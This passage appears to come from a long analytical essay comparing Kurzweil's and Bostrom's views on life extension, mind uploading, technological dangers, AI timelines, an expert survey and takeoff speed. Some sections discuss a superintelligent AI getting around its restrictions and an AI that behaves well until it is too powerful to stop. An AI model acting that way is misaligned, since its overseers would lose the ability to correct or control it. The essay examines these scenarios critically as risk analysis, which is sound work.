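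Kurzweil argues that AI will speed up the research by testing treatments on simulated bodies. His favourite example is Moderna's Covid vaccine, which he says took two days to design on a computer and ten months to test. The example weakens his case, because the computer sped up only the design, which took less than 1% of the time. He expects simulation to shorten the tests to a few days too, but admits that simulating a whole body is more complicated. Simulation is especially hard for ageing, because scientists can't be sure that it predicts deaths decades ahead until they have compared its predictions with what happened to people who took the treatment. For death rates to be falling by 8% a year by 2032, treatments that work on people who are already old would have to be in wide use within six years.

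Kurzweil takes 80 pills a day, according to TIME. In case they don't keep him alive, he has signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of reviving it later.

### Whether a computer would understand anything

If most of a person's thinking moves to computers, it matters whether computers can understand or experience anything. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that running a program can never be enough for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces his best-known argument to 1980. In it, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering Chinese messages. His answers look to people outside like those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running the program doesn't make it understand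 Chinese.

Searle used this argument against Kurzweil in 1999, in a review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He replaced the Chinese messages with chess positions, so that a man who has never heard of chess could win games by looking up meaningless symbols in a book. In Searle's view, the computer that beat the world champion understood no more than this man would. Searle said that Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with reproducing it. Just as a perfect simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, he argued, a perfect simulation of a brain needn't be conscious. He also applied the argument to neural networks, which modern AI systems use, by pointing out that an ordinary symbol-processing computer can carry out any computation a neural network can.

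Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man in the room is only one part of a system. He argued that none of his own neurons understands English, but he does, because the understanding lies in the pattern of connections between them. In the same way, the understanding of Chinese would belong to the whole system of man, rules and notes. He also said that an artificial stomach, unlike a simulated one, could digest a pizza, and that he was proposing the equivalent for the brain. *RE*, a mailing-list post (Angelica, 2001), quotes a longer reply in which he argued that Searle's reasoning would also imply that the human brain doesn't understand anything.

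Searle thought the systems reply missed the point. The man can't get from the symbols to their meaning, and Searle saw no reason the whole system could if it too had only symbols. He also said "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous. A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person doing arithmetic, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts.

Kurzweil's point about neurons shows that a system can understand something that none of its parts does, so the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter. But it doesn't show that a system of man and rule book understands anything. The artificial stomach supports his case less, since it works by producing acid and enzymes, and nobody knows what the brain's equivalent would be. Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of other materials, provided that it could do whatever real brains do to cause consciousness.

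This objection matters a great deal for the merger, though it doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts of what machines will be able to do. Searle assumed for the sake of argument that they would do everything Kurzweil predicted, and later raised much the same objection to Bostrom's 2014 book. If Searle is right, when someone has moved nearly all their thinking to the cloud, the small biological remainder might be the only conscious part, and eventually no consciousness might be left. Kurzweil has no test that would rule this out. He says that no experiment can prove that anything is conscious, and that his willingness to consider a machine conscious if it passes a rigorous Turing test is a philosophical belief.

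### Whether the person would survive

Kurzweil has also asked whether, if the computers are conscious, the mind in them would still be the same person. In his essay on this question in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he begins by observing that the material in his body keeps changing. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. This suggests that a person is a pattern of matter and energy.

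The difficulty is that a pattern can be copied. If someone scanned Kurzweil in his sleep and built a perfect duplicate, it would share his pattern and remember his childhood. But he wouldn't agree to die just because the duplicate was alive, so he concludes that the copy is someone else. Now suppose surgeons gradually replace his brain with electronic parts that work the same way. He would seem to survive each step, as people with cochlear implants do. Yet the result would be the same as if they had copied him and destroyed the original.

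By 2012 he was more confident about the gradual case. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, Kurzweil (2012) compares gradual replacement to the natural replacement of cells and says that it won't break the continuity of a person's identity. The comparison is imperfect because most neurons last a lifetime, though much of their material turns over. Natural turnover also replaces biological parts with more of the same kind, so it shows that a person can survive a change of material without showing that they can survive a change from neurons to electronics.

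Searle thought the appeal to gradual replacement abandoned Kurzweil's main thesis. Kurzweil had written in 1999 that people "will be software, not hardware", in which case it shouldn't matter how the software reaches the new machine. If the gradual method is safer than copying, something besides the software must matter. Searle also wondered what would happen if a person made a million copies of themselves. They couldn't all own the same house or be married to the same spouse.

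Kurzweil's scenario for the 2030s mostly avoids the question of whether the person survives. The biological brain stays in place while computers add to it, so there is no duplicate and the original has not yet been replaced. The question returns when the brain dies. Someone who thinks a person is whatever carries on the same stream of thought can say the person survives as the part in the cloud, which by then does almost all the thinking. Those who think a person is a living brain will say the person has died and left behind a very capable program with their memories.

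Backups are harder to defend, because a person rebuilt from a backup is a copy, and by the reasoning of Kurzweil's 2002 essay, a copy is someone else. In 1999 he wrote that immortality would be "a matter of being sufficiently careful to make frequent backups", and in 2005 he still expected people to store the contents of their brains and rebuild them if necessary.

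## Kurzweil on the dangers and on giving technologies up

Kurzweil doesn't take it for granted that people will survive the technologies that would let them merge with machines. He thinks giving up whole fields of research would make the dangers worse, and he wants governments to spend far more on defences instead. But he admits that no defence is certain to work against AI.

Kurzweil has worried about the dangers of technology since the mid-1980s. While writing his first book, he feared that people with ordinary laboratory equipment would soon be able to create new diseases, but he left this out to avoid giving anyone ideas. Critics complained that the book ignored the pitfalls of technology, so he discussed them in his 1999 book. Diplomatic Courier's review of his 2024 book still places him firmly among those who expect AI to bring a utopia.

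### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, just after Kurzweil debated Searle at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of the 1999 book to read, and Joy felt sure it understated the dangers. Joy (2000) argued in the *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products, such as microbes and tiny robots, can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

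Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually required large facilities. Joy thought the newer technologies would require little more than knowledge, which would let small groups cause mass destruction. Companies were developing them for profit, so governments couldn't keep the work inside military laboratories.

Joy considered defences but rejected them. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed an artificial immune system for the planet, made of machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

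Joy's precedent for giving up a technology was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because they took enormous effort to create but would be easy for others to copy, and an international treaty banned them in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly kept a large weapons programme going. Joy accepted that checking on commercial laboratories would be even harder and would require companies and individuals to give up some privacy.

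He also reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which means the risk could still be almost one in two.

### Kurzweil's reply

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about how much research to give up. He expanded this argument in a chapter of his 2005 book.

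Kurzweil thinks nobody could ban a field like nanotechnology without banning most other technology too. Nanotechnology will come from hundreds of small, seemingly harmless steps by people trying to make chips, medical devices and other products smaller, and he thinks only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them all. A ban would also mean going without the cures and cheap goods that the same research should produce. Some people would carry on in secret, and they would tend to be the least responsible ones, while the researchers who might have built defences would no longer have the tools.

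Kurzweil supports narrow restrictions. He endorses a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, with exceptions for defensive systems and space probes. He also accepts temporary, well-defined moratoriums, such as the one in 1975, when biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they agreed on safety rules. He says those rules have worked well.

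Most of all, he wants faster work on defences. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him on the contest between defence and attack: "This is a race, and there is no alternative." He asked the US Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, and he proposed random blood tests around the world to catch unknown diseases early. He was encouraged by the SARS outbreak of 2003, when researchers sequenced the virus in 31 days, compared with fifteen years for HIV.

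Kurzweil's argument is convincing against a ban on all nanotechnology, but Joy later told him that he had never meant a total ban. Joy wanted to prohibit self-replicating nanotechnology and to keep the genomes of dangerous microbes off the Internet, and Kurzweil largely agrees with both. Their main disagreement is over whether defences can keep up with the threats. Kurzweil's claim that bans drive research underground is most plausible for work that a few people can do cheaply, and much less plausible for a project that needs a huge factory.

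### Runaway nanotechnology

Kurzweil thinks that useful nanotechnology will require trillions of nanobots and that the practical way to make so many is to have them copy themselves. If the limits on copying failed, the nanobots could consume living things for their carbon. Writers on nanotechnology call this scenario "gray goo".

Kurzweil estimates that living things contain about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that a nanobot would need about 10⁶. Using up all that carbon would take 10³⁹ nanobots, which a single nanobot could produce in about 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, a minimum estimated by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, this would take about three and a half hours. A thousandfold error in either of the first two figures would change the total by only ten doublings, or 17 minutes.

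In practice, a single outbreak would take weeks to circle the globe, because such small machines can't travel fast. An attacker could avoid this delay by first spreading nanobots thinly over the whole planet, using only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. The nanobots would then need about 50 doublings, or roughly 90 minutes, to consume all living matter. Ten doublings before the end, about a thousandth of it would be gone, and anyone who noticed only then would have 17 minutes to respond.

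Nobody has built a machine like this, and some scientists doubt that anyone can. The chemist Richard Smalley called even the idea of nanobots working in the bloodstream "silly". Kurzweil admits that the safeguards he endorses would prevent accidents more reliably than attacks. One safeguard, the "broadcast architecture", would require each nanobot to get its copying instructions from a secure central server. A determined attacker could modify the nanobots to store the instructions, much as people strip the copy protection from music files.

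He therefore returns to Drexler's idea of an immune system made of defensive nanobots. He answers Joy that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, but people would die within weeks without one. In an imaginary conversation in the 2005 book, Charles Darwin points out that the defensive nanobots would be everywhere and able to multiply, just like the attacker's, and that a hacker might turn them against people. Kurzweil replies only that "we'll have to be careful about that".

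### Whether computer viruses are a fair comparison

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up is the history of computer viruses. When they first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks. Programmers developed protection against them with almost no regulation, and in 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks.

Security companies have time to react to a new computer virus, because they can study it after it has infected some machines and then send out an update that protects the rest. An engineered disease with a long incubation period could infect huge numbers of people before the first of them fell ill. Even when scientists know what they are fighting, the response can be slow, as the months of testing for Moderna's Covid vaccine showed. A two-stage nanobot attack would leave only minutes to respond.

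Failures of computer security are also rarely fatal. Owners can wipe an infected computer and restore their files, so it makes sense to compare the average damage with the average benefit. For a threat that could kill everyone, the relevant measure is the chance that the defence ever fails. If the defence had a 99% chance of holding each year, it would have a 37% chance of holding for a century. Even at 99.9% a year, the chance would be about 90%.

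Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He replied that society would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat, which seems right. He also replied that most people who write computer viruses wouldn't release one that killed people, but that is little comfort if one person is enough, and Kurzweil says that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter suicide terrorists. In the same chapter he says that people can't rely on trial and error against existential risks, but trial and error is how programmers learned to control computer viruses.

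So the comparison doesn't show that defences would hold. Joy's bans wouldn't necessarily work better, since they would also have to succeed every year. If a ban failed, the attacker might face a world that had never developed any defences.

### AI as the last danger

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected each new technology to deal with the dangers of the one before. Virus-killing nanobots would end the threat from engineered diseases in the 2020s, and AI would protect people from hostile nanobots. AI has since advanced much faster than nanotechnology, and the virus-killing nanobots don't exist. The scheme also includes nothing to protect people from AI. In an imaginary conversation in the book, Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, says that AI will help only if it is on our side, and Kurzweil agrees.

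Kurzweil calls unfriendly AI an even more serious existential risk than nanobots, and says there can be no absolute protection against it. The broadcast architecture works only because nanobots aren't intelligent. He argues that no purely technical strategy will work against AI, because a greater intelligence will always get around measures designed by a lesser one. Vinge had made a similar argument, comparing such an AI to a prisoner who thinks faster than his jailers.

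Kurzweil relies instead on his expectation that AI will be part of us and so share our values. He adds that customers will accept or reject each step in its development. He thinks the best preparation is to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge now, and he admits that this is vague.

Kurzweil seems too pessimistic about technical work and too optimistic about markets. Engineers might still be able to build an AI that doesn't want to escape its restrictions, as Yudkowsky hoped to do, even if a more intelligent system that wanted to escape may well succeed. Customers can reject products that visibly fail them, but they are less likely to notice hidden faults or to reject a product because it endangers somebody else. Bostrom worries mainly about an AI that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, and customers would buy such a system.

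By 2024 Kurzweil gave technical research more weight. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from his book of that year, Kurzweil (2024) says people should focus on making AI safe and aligned. He sees promise in research on ways to make an AI reveal everything relevant that it knows, instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He still doubts that people will understand most of a superintelligent system's decisions, even if it explains them, just as the best human Go player wouldn't fully grasp the explanations of a program that played far better.

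Kurzweil also warns in the essay that countries will have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and may neglect safety as a result. He now presents market acceptance as "one hopeful argument", and he welcomes early steps towards regulation, including the European Union's AI Act. Overall he is "cautiously optimistic", partly because people have avoided nuclear war. But luck may explain a good deal of that. His 2005 book cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had a 33 to 50% chance of ending in all-out nuclear war.

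### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Its first signatories, more than 1,100 people, included Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). They asked AI laboratories to use the pause to develop shared safety rules, with outside experts checking that everyone followed them, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories couldn't agree to pause quickly (Fortune, 2023).

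Kurzweil didn't sign. In a short reply that April, *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), he called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical. He also thought that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't, and that a pause would hold back benefits in medicine, education and energy. He believed more tailored measures could address the signers' concerns.

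This is consistent with his 2005 position, which allowed moratoriums only if they were well defined and targeted. But a vague proposal is fairly easy to fix, for example by limiting the amount of computing used to train a system. Such a limit would become harder to enforce over time, which is a serious problem for a permanent ban but hardly matters for a six-month pause. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $550,000 in ten years.

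The stronger objection is that a pause is hard to coordinate. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, wrote that six months after the letter, companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. This fits Kurzweil's prediction that a voluntary pause wouldn't hold, although it is little evidence of what governments could have enforced. The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, also doubts that restraint would last, because AI will give its makers immense power. He still thinks people should not build human-level AI unless they can show that it is stable and obedient. A policy can be right even if people are unlikely to follow it, and Kurzweil's argument from competition doesn't show that racing ahead is safe.

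### The years before the merger

The main objection to Kurzweil's reassurance is that it doesn't cover the years between human-level AI in 2029 and brain connections in the 2030s. In his 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil first says that machines will match human intelligence and then "soar past it", and later describes tiny robots in people's brains. If the connections arrive in 2035, computing per dollar will have grown more than twentyfold since 2029, while unassisted human brains will have stayed the same. If they require nanobots and so don't arrive until the 2040s, the growth will be at least 300-fold.

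Kurzweil comes closest to an answer in the 2024 essay, where he says that "we are already a human-machine civilization". He thinks AI will be "us" in an important sense even before anyone connects to it, because it is emerging from an economy that people built to solve human problems. Language models give this view some support, since they learn from human writing. But a system can learn what people value without acting on it, and human writing contains cruelty and deceit as well as ethics.

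Merging with AI might not solve the problem even if it happened in time. Kurzweil expects people's thinking to be largely non-biological by the late 2030s, and he asks where human decision-making will be by then. If the non-biological part had goals of its own, connecting it to a person's brain would give it more influence over the person. Engineers would therefore have to align AI before people merged with it.

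## Bostrom on when superintelligence arrives and how fast it grows

Bostrom gives ranges and probabilities rather than naming years as Kurzweil does. In his 2014 book, he put more weight on late dates for human-level AI than the experts he had surveyed, but he expected superintelligence to follow sooner than they did. His argument depends more on the speed of this transition, because a fast one would leave people little time to correct mistakes. He had some good reasons to expect a fast transition, but at least one of the main ones looks weak now, and economists still don't know whether AI research would speed itself up without limit.

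### The 1998 estimate

Bostrom's first attempt to predict when superintelligence would arrive was much like Kurzweil's. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for expecting it in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power, used Moore's law to work out when computers would match it, and guessed how long the software would take to develop.

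Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit and took as his lower limit 10¹⁴, Moravec's estimate from the retina, which Kurzweil later used too. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so supercomputer speed had to double about six times to reach the lower limit and sixteen times to reach the upper one. Bostrom allowed for doubling times of 12 or 18 months, which meant supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

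Bostrom's hardware forecast was largely accurate. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that an IBM supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. He was more cautious than Kurzweil about extrapolating trends, and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

Like Kurzweil, Bostrom was roughly right about the hardware but wrong about where the software would come from. He offered "a wild guess" that within fifteen years neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them. He was encouraged by evidence that the neocortex is flexible. When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. He inferred that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that scientists were close to finding them. The fifteen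 years ended in 2012 without that happening. Engineers now train language models with backpropagation, a method Bostrom had written worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well.

In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom noted that he had outlined only "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, and that someone could also make a case against it. Overall, he put the probability below 50%. He had made a looser claim in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century".

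By 2014 Bostrom had loosened his timeline further. He wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that superintelligence seemed "somewhat likely" to arrive sometime this century, and that his argument didn't require anyone to predict when. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) repeated that the timing is difficult to predict, but said that superintelligence would come shortly after human-level AI.

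Bostrom's 2014 forecast is so loose that almost anything that happens this century would be compatible with it, whereas Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 will soon prove right or wrong. Such a loose forecast may be honest if nobody knows, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide how urgently to prepare.

### The expert survey

Bostrom also surveyed other people's predictions in 2012 and 2013 with the philosopher Vincent Müller, and they reported the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked respondents by which year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine able to do most human jobs would exist, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime.

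| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human level | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
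| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

The years and the chances of superintelligence are medians, while the last column gives averages.

The often-quoted overall median of 2040 depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. The median in each of the other groups was 2048 or 2050. The 2075 date for a 90% probability is also a little too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out of the calculation the 28 people who thought the probability would never get that high.

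People who think human-level AI is a confused idea may also have been less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias in who replied, they pressed 28 people who had not answered, but got only three more answers, too few to rule it out. Two of the three came from highly cited researchers, who expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did.

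Müller and Bostrom noted that people tend to predict AI will arrive in about 25 years, no matter when they make the prediction. The median answer from their own respondents was 27 or 28 years. Answers also depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. At a 2006 conference of AI researchers, 41% of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

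The respondents had no clear idea where the breakthrough would come from. When asked which research approaches might contribute most, they could choose several, and 48% chose cognitive science. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced today's language models, each got 35% to 40%. None of the highly cited researchers chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46% of the people from the AGI conferences. Because the respondents agreed so little on the method, the dates they gave were probably not much more than impressions.

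On average, the survey's respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad long-term outcome at 31%, and the chance of a good or extremely good one at 52%. The 31% is the average of their probability estimates, not the share of respondents who expected a bad outcome.

The median survey respondent saw only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought such a quick transition more likely. He also thought the experts were too confident in giving human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075, since he saw more than a 10% chance that it would not exist even by 2100. He concluded from the survey only that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and might come much sooner or much later.

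### Routes to superintelligence

Bostrom was more confident that superintelligence would arrive eventually, partly because he saw several ways to get there. If one fails, another may work.

The most direct path to superintelligence is to write software that learns. Some writers argue that this must be feasible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should do better. Bostrom thought this argument was weaker than it looks. Engineers have matched evolution at flight but not at self-repair or immune defence. Evolution's success shows only that designing intelligence can't be harder than what evolution did, but doing even that could still be far too hard for people.

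Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, and he added a factor of ten for other animals. The simplest models need about 1,000 calculations a second to simulate one neuron. Replaying a billion years of evolution in a single year would therefore take about 10³⁷ calculations per second. The Google system that Kurzweil cited for 2023 would have to double in speed 58 times to reach this, which would take almost eighty years at sixteen months per doubling. Engineers would need to find shortcuts, as they did with neural networks.

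Another route is whole brain emulation, which Cannon raised against Allen. People would scan a particular brain and run it as software, without needing to understand how it works. An emulation on a fast computer would at first be a human mind running at high speed, which Vinge would have called weakly superhuman. Programmers might then improve it.

Biological enhancement would be slower. Parents could select embryos for genes linked to intelligence, but even with excellent genetic tests they would have to wait for the children to grow up. Drugs might improve concentration or memory, though Bostrom expected further gains to be harder to find after the easiest ones. Better organizations and networks also make humanity as a whole more capable, but only gradually.

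Bostrom was pessimistic about connecting brains to computers, at least at first. Kurzweil's singularity depends on this route, so the two men disagree about how superintelligence will arrive as well as when. If Bostrom is right, machines will become superintelligent on their own before people can merge with them.

Bostrom expected machines to surpass people because of their advantages over brains. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles. A computer can fill a warehouse, while the skull limits the size of a brain. Software is also easy to copy and edit. Once one program learns a skill, a billion copies could have it within hours, whereas every surgeon has to go through medical school. These advantages make it plausible that machines could eventually far surpass people, but Bostrom needed a further argument to show that this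 would happen quickly.

### The growth equation

That argument starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If one system improves twice as fast as another with the same optimization power, it has half the recalcitrance.

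Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimization power and R is the recalcitrance. He acknowledged that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. It is still useful for working out what follows from different assumptions.

In the first case, a fixed team works on a system whose recalcitrance never changes. O/R is then constant, so intelligence grows linearly. It gains the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

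Now suppose that the system does the research itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, O = cI. If recalcitrance stays constant, then

dI/dt = (c/R)I,

and intelligence grows exponentially, like computing power in Kurzweil's simplest model.

Finally, suppose that each improvement also makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, R = s/I. Then

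dI/dt = (c/s)I²,

which is the same runaway equation as for Good's explosion. Intelligence becomes infinite after a time of s/(cI₀), where I₀ is its starting level.

Recalcitrance can also rise, for example when the easiest improvements come first. If it rises in proportion to the system's intelligence (R = sI), the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra effort the system can apply. Its intelligence then grows linearly, so a feedback loop of self-improvement is not enough to cause an explosion.

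The philosopher Toby Ord describes a more general formula that economists use for this kind of growth. Applied to intelligence, it is dI/dt = kIᵖ, where the power p measures the strength of the feedback. If intelligence rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about p%. Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1, and for any p above 1, intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

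The time this takes depends on both p and the initial growth rate. The table is based on intelligence initially growing by 50% a year.

| p | Type of growth | Time to become 1,000 times as intelligent | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | about 2,000 years | never |
| 0.5 | Faster than a line, slower than an exponential | about 120 years | never |
| 1 | Exponential | 14 years | never |
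| 1.1 | Explosive | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | Explosive | 3.9 years | 4 years |
| 2 | Explosive | 2 years | 2 years |

When p is below 1, small differences in feedback can change the time needed for a thousandfold gain in intelligence from decades to millennia. Above 1, whether the curve reaches infinity matters less than it seems to. With p = 1.1, a system becomes a thousand times as intelligent only about four years sooner than under exponential growth.

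All of this assumes a scale on which "a thousand times as intelligent" means something. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this part of Bostrom's book, asked whether a computer is twice as smart as another if it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time. There is no obvious answer. The choice of scale can also change the shape of the curve, since exponential growth would become a straight line if researchers measured intelligence by its logarithm.

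### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. It begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to the information and tools of 2014. The machine later matches the combined ability of all humanity, and the takeoff ends when it vastly exceeds that ability.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to negotiate treaties, train experts and try different policies. A moderate one lasts months or years. Governments could use existing institutions but wouldn't have time to build new ones, and a small group might be able to keep its progress secret. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People might not notice anything unusual until it was too late, so their fate would depend on preparations they had already made.

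The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates fall near the boundary between moderate and slow, although his singularity has a different finishing line.

Bostrom admitted that a moderate or fast takeoff would be unprecedented. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He still thought a slow takeoff unlikely, because he expected optimization power to rise sharply around human level while recalcitrance stayed low or fell.

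Bostrom expected optimization power to increase for two reasons. A machine that could do a person's work would attract much more money and talent. Later, it might pass a point he called the crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. Each gain in ability would then increase the effort going into the next one.

His reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were more varied. Programmers might have everything ready except a single insight. A project could buy many times more hardware as soon as its software worked. A machine that could read as well as a person, but much faster, could quickly absorb everything people had put on the Internet. He also thought observers might miss how quickly a machine was improving, because they would regard every system below human level as stupid.

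Bostrom concluded that a moderate or fast takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. His definition of fast is demanding. Under the equation with p = 2, a system that runs away within a day would have to start out improving by 100% a day. Self-improvement alone doesn't explain how it would reach that rate, so he needed something else to cause a sudden jump, such as a missing insight or a large stock of unused text and hardware.

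### Whether the easy gains would still be there

The strongest criticism in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* was that this stock would already be used up. One reader asked why a machine that could read extremely fast wouldn't have read most of the Internet before reaching human level. Similarly, if extra hardware were cheap and useful, the machine's owners would presumably have bought it already.

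This objection has held up well. Language models acquired their abilities partly from training on huge collections of text, long before they could do most human jobs. Companies also kept spending more on computing as the models improved. So far, the gains that Bostrom thought a human-level machine might make in a sudden burst have come gradually, in models below human level.

Another reader replied that a less intelligent machine might be unable to use these resources at all. For example, it might not be able to read until its designers found the right algorithm. That is possible, but then finding the algorithm would cause the jump, and Bostrom gave no particular reason to expect one big insight at the end. The same reader suggested that a human-level machine could earn or steal the money for more hardware. This would matter for a small group of hackers, but much less for a project that is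 already spending as much as it can.

Extra money may not speed up research much either. The guide's author looked at renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980. Technical progress was surprisingly steady and bore little relation to the funding. This is one example, presented as a first look, but it is some evidence against assuming that attention and money would bring rapid progress.

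### Whether one project could improve itself

Hanson, the economist whose growth estimates Bostrom quotes, objects to the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Any company relies on suppliers for its chips, electricity, tools and much else. To reach the crossover, a project would have to produce most of what it needs to improve itself.

The guide uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its employees spent about 0.5% of their time searching, they would save 0.05% of their working hours, so the next improvement would arrive only slightly sooner. The feedback would be strong only if Google's products did most of its employees' work.

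Hanson also asks why the same argument doesn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself. People have used computers to design better computers ever since, but no project has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world.

Engelbart's tools helped people do research, whereas an AI could take over the research itself. An AI company that automated its own research would have much stronger feedback than Google gets from its search engine. It would still need other companies to make its chips, and those companies could use similar AI systems.

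Hanson's objection is also compatible with a very rapid transition across the whole economy. Bostrom took Hanson's historical figures to suggest that the world economy might one day double every two weeks. In that case everyone's capacity would grow quickly, without one project necessarily getting far ahead. Bostrom therefore needs separate arguments that the transition will be fast and that it will be concentrated in one place, and the second is harder to make.

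### Whether research gets harder

A more general objection is that discoveries become harder to make as a field matures. In the equation, recalcitrance would then rise with intelligence. If effort grows only in proportion to intelligence, any steady rise in recalcitrance brings p below 1, so there is no explosion.

The best reply is that effort could rise faster than intelligence, because software can be copied. Suppose an improvement makes an AI researcher twice as capable and halves the computing power needed to run it. Its developer can then run twice as many copies, each twice as good, so total effort quadruples. If recalcitrance doubles, research gets twice as fast each time intelligence doubles, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises by less, growth is faster than exponential.

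In this example the copies never get in one another's way. In practice, ten thousand researchers rarely produce ten thousand times as much as one, and copies of the same program might have many of the same ideas. Whether p is above or below 1 therefore depends on how much extra copies help and on how fast problems get harder. Bostrom's discussion includes no measurements of either.

A related argument concerns speed. Suppose human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers then replace them. The AI systems think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years in total, the computers would be infinitely fast.

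The technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that faster thinking is soon held up by slower processes. If half of the original two years is spent building factories and running physical tests that can't be sped up, every doubling takes at least a year, however fast the AI systems think. Growth stays exponential, but speed no longer becomes infinite after four years. Designers could find ways to shorten the tests too, but they would have to keep shortening them in proportion to their own speed.

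### Bottlenecks in AI research

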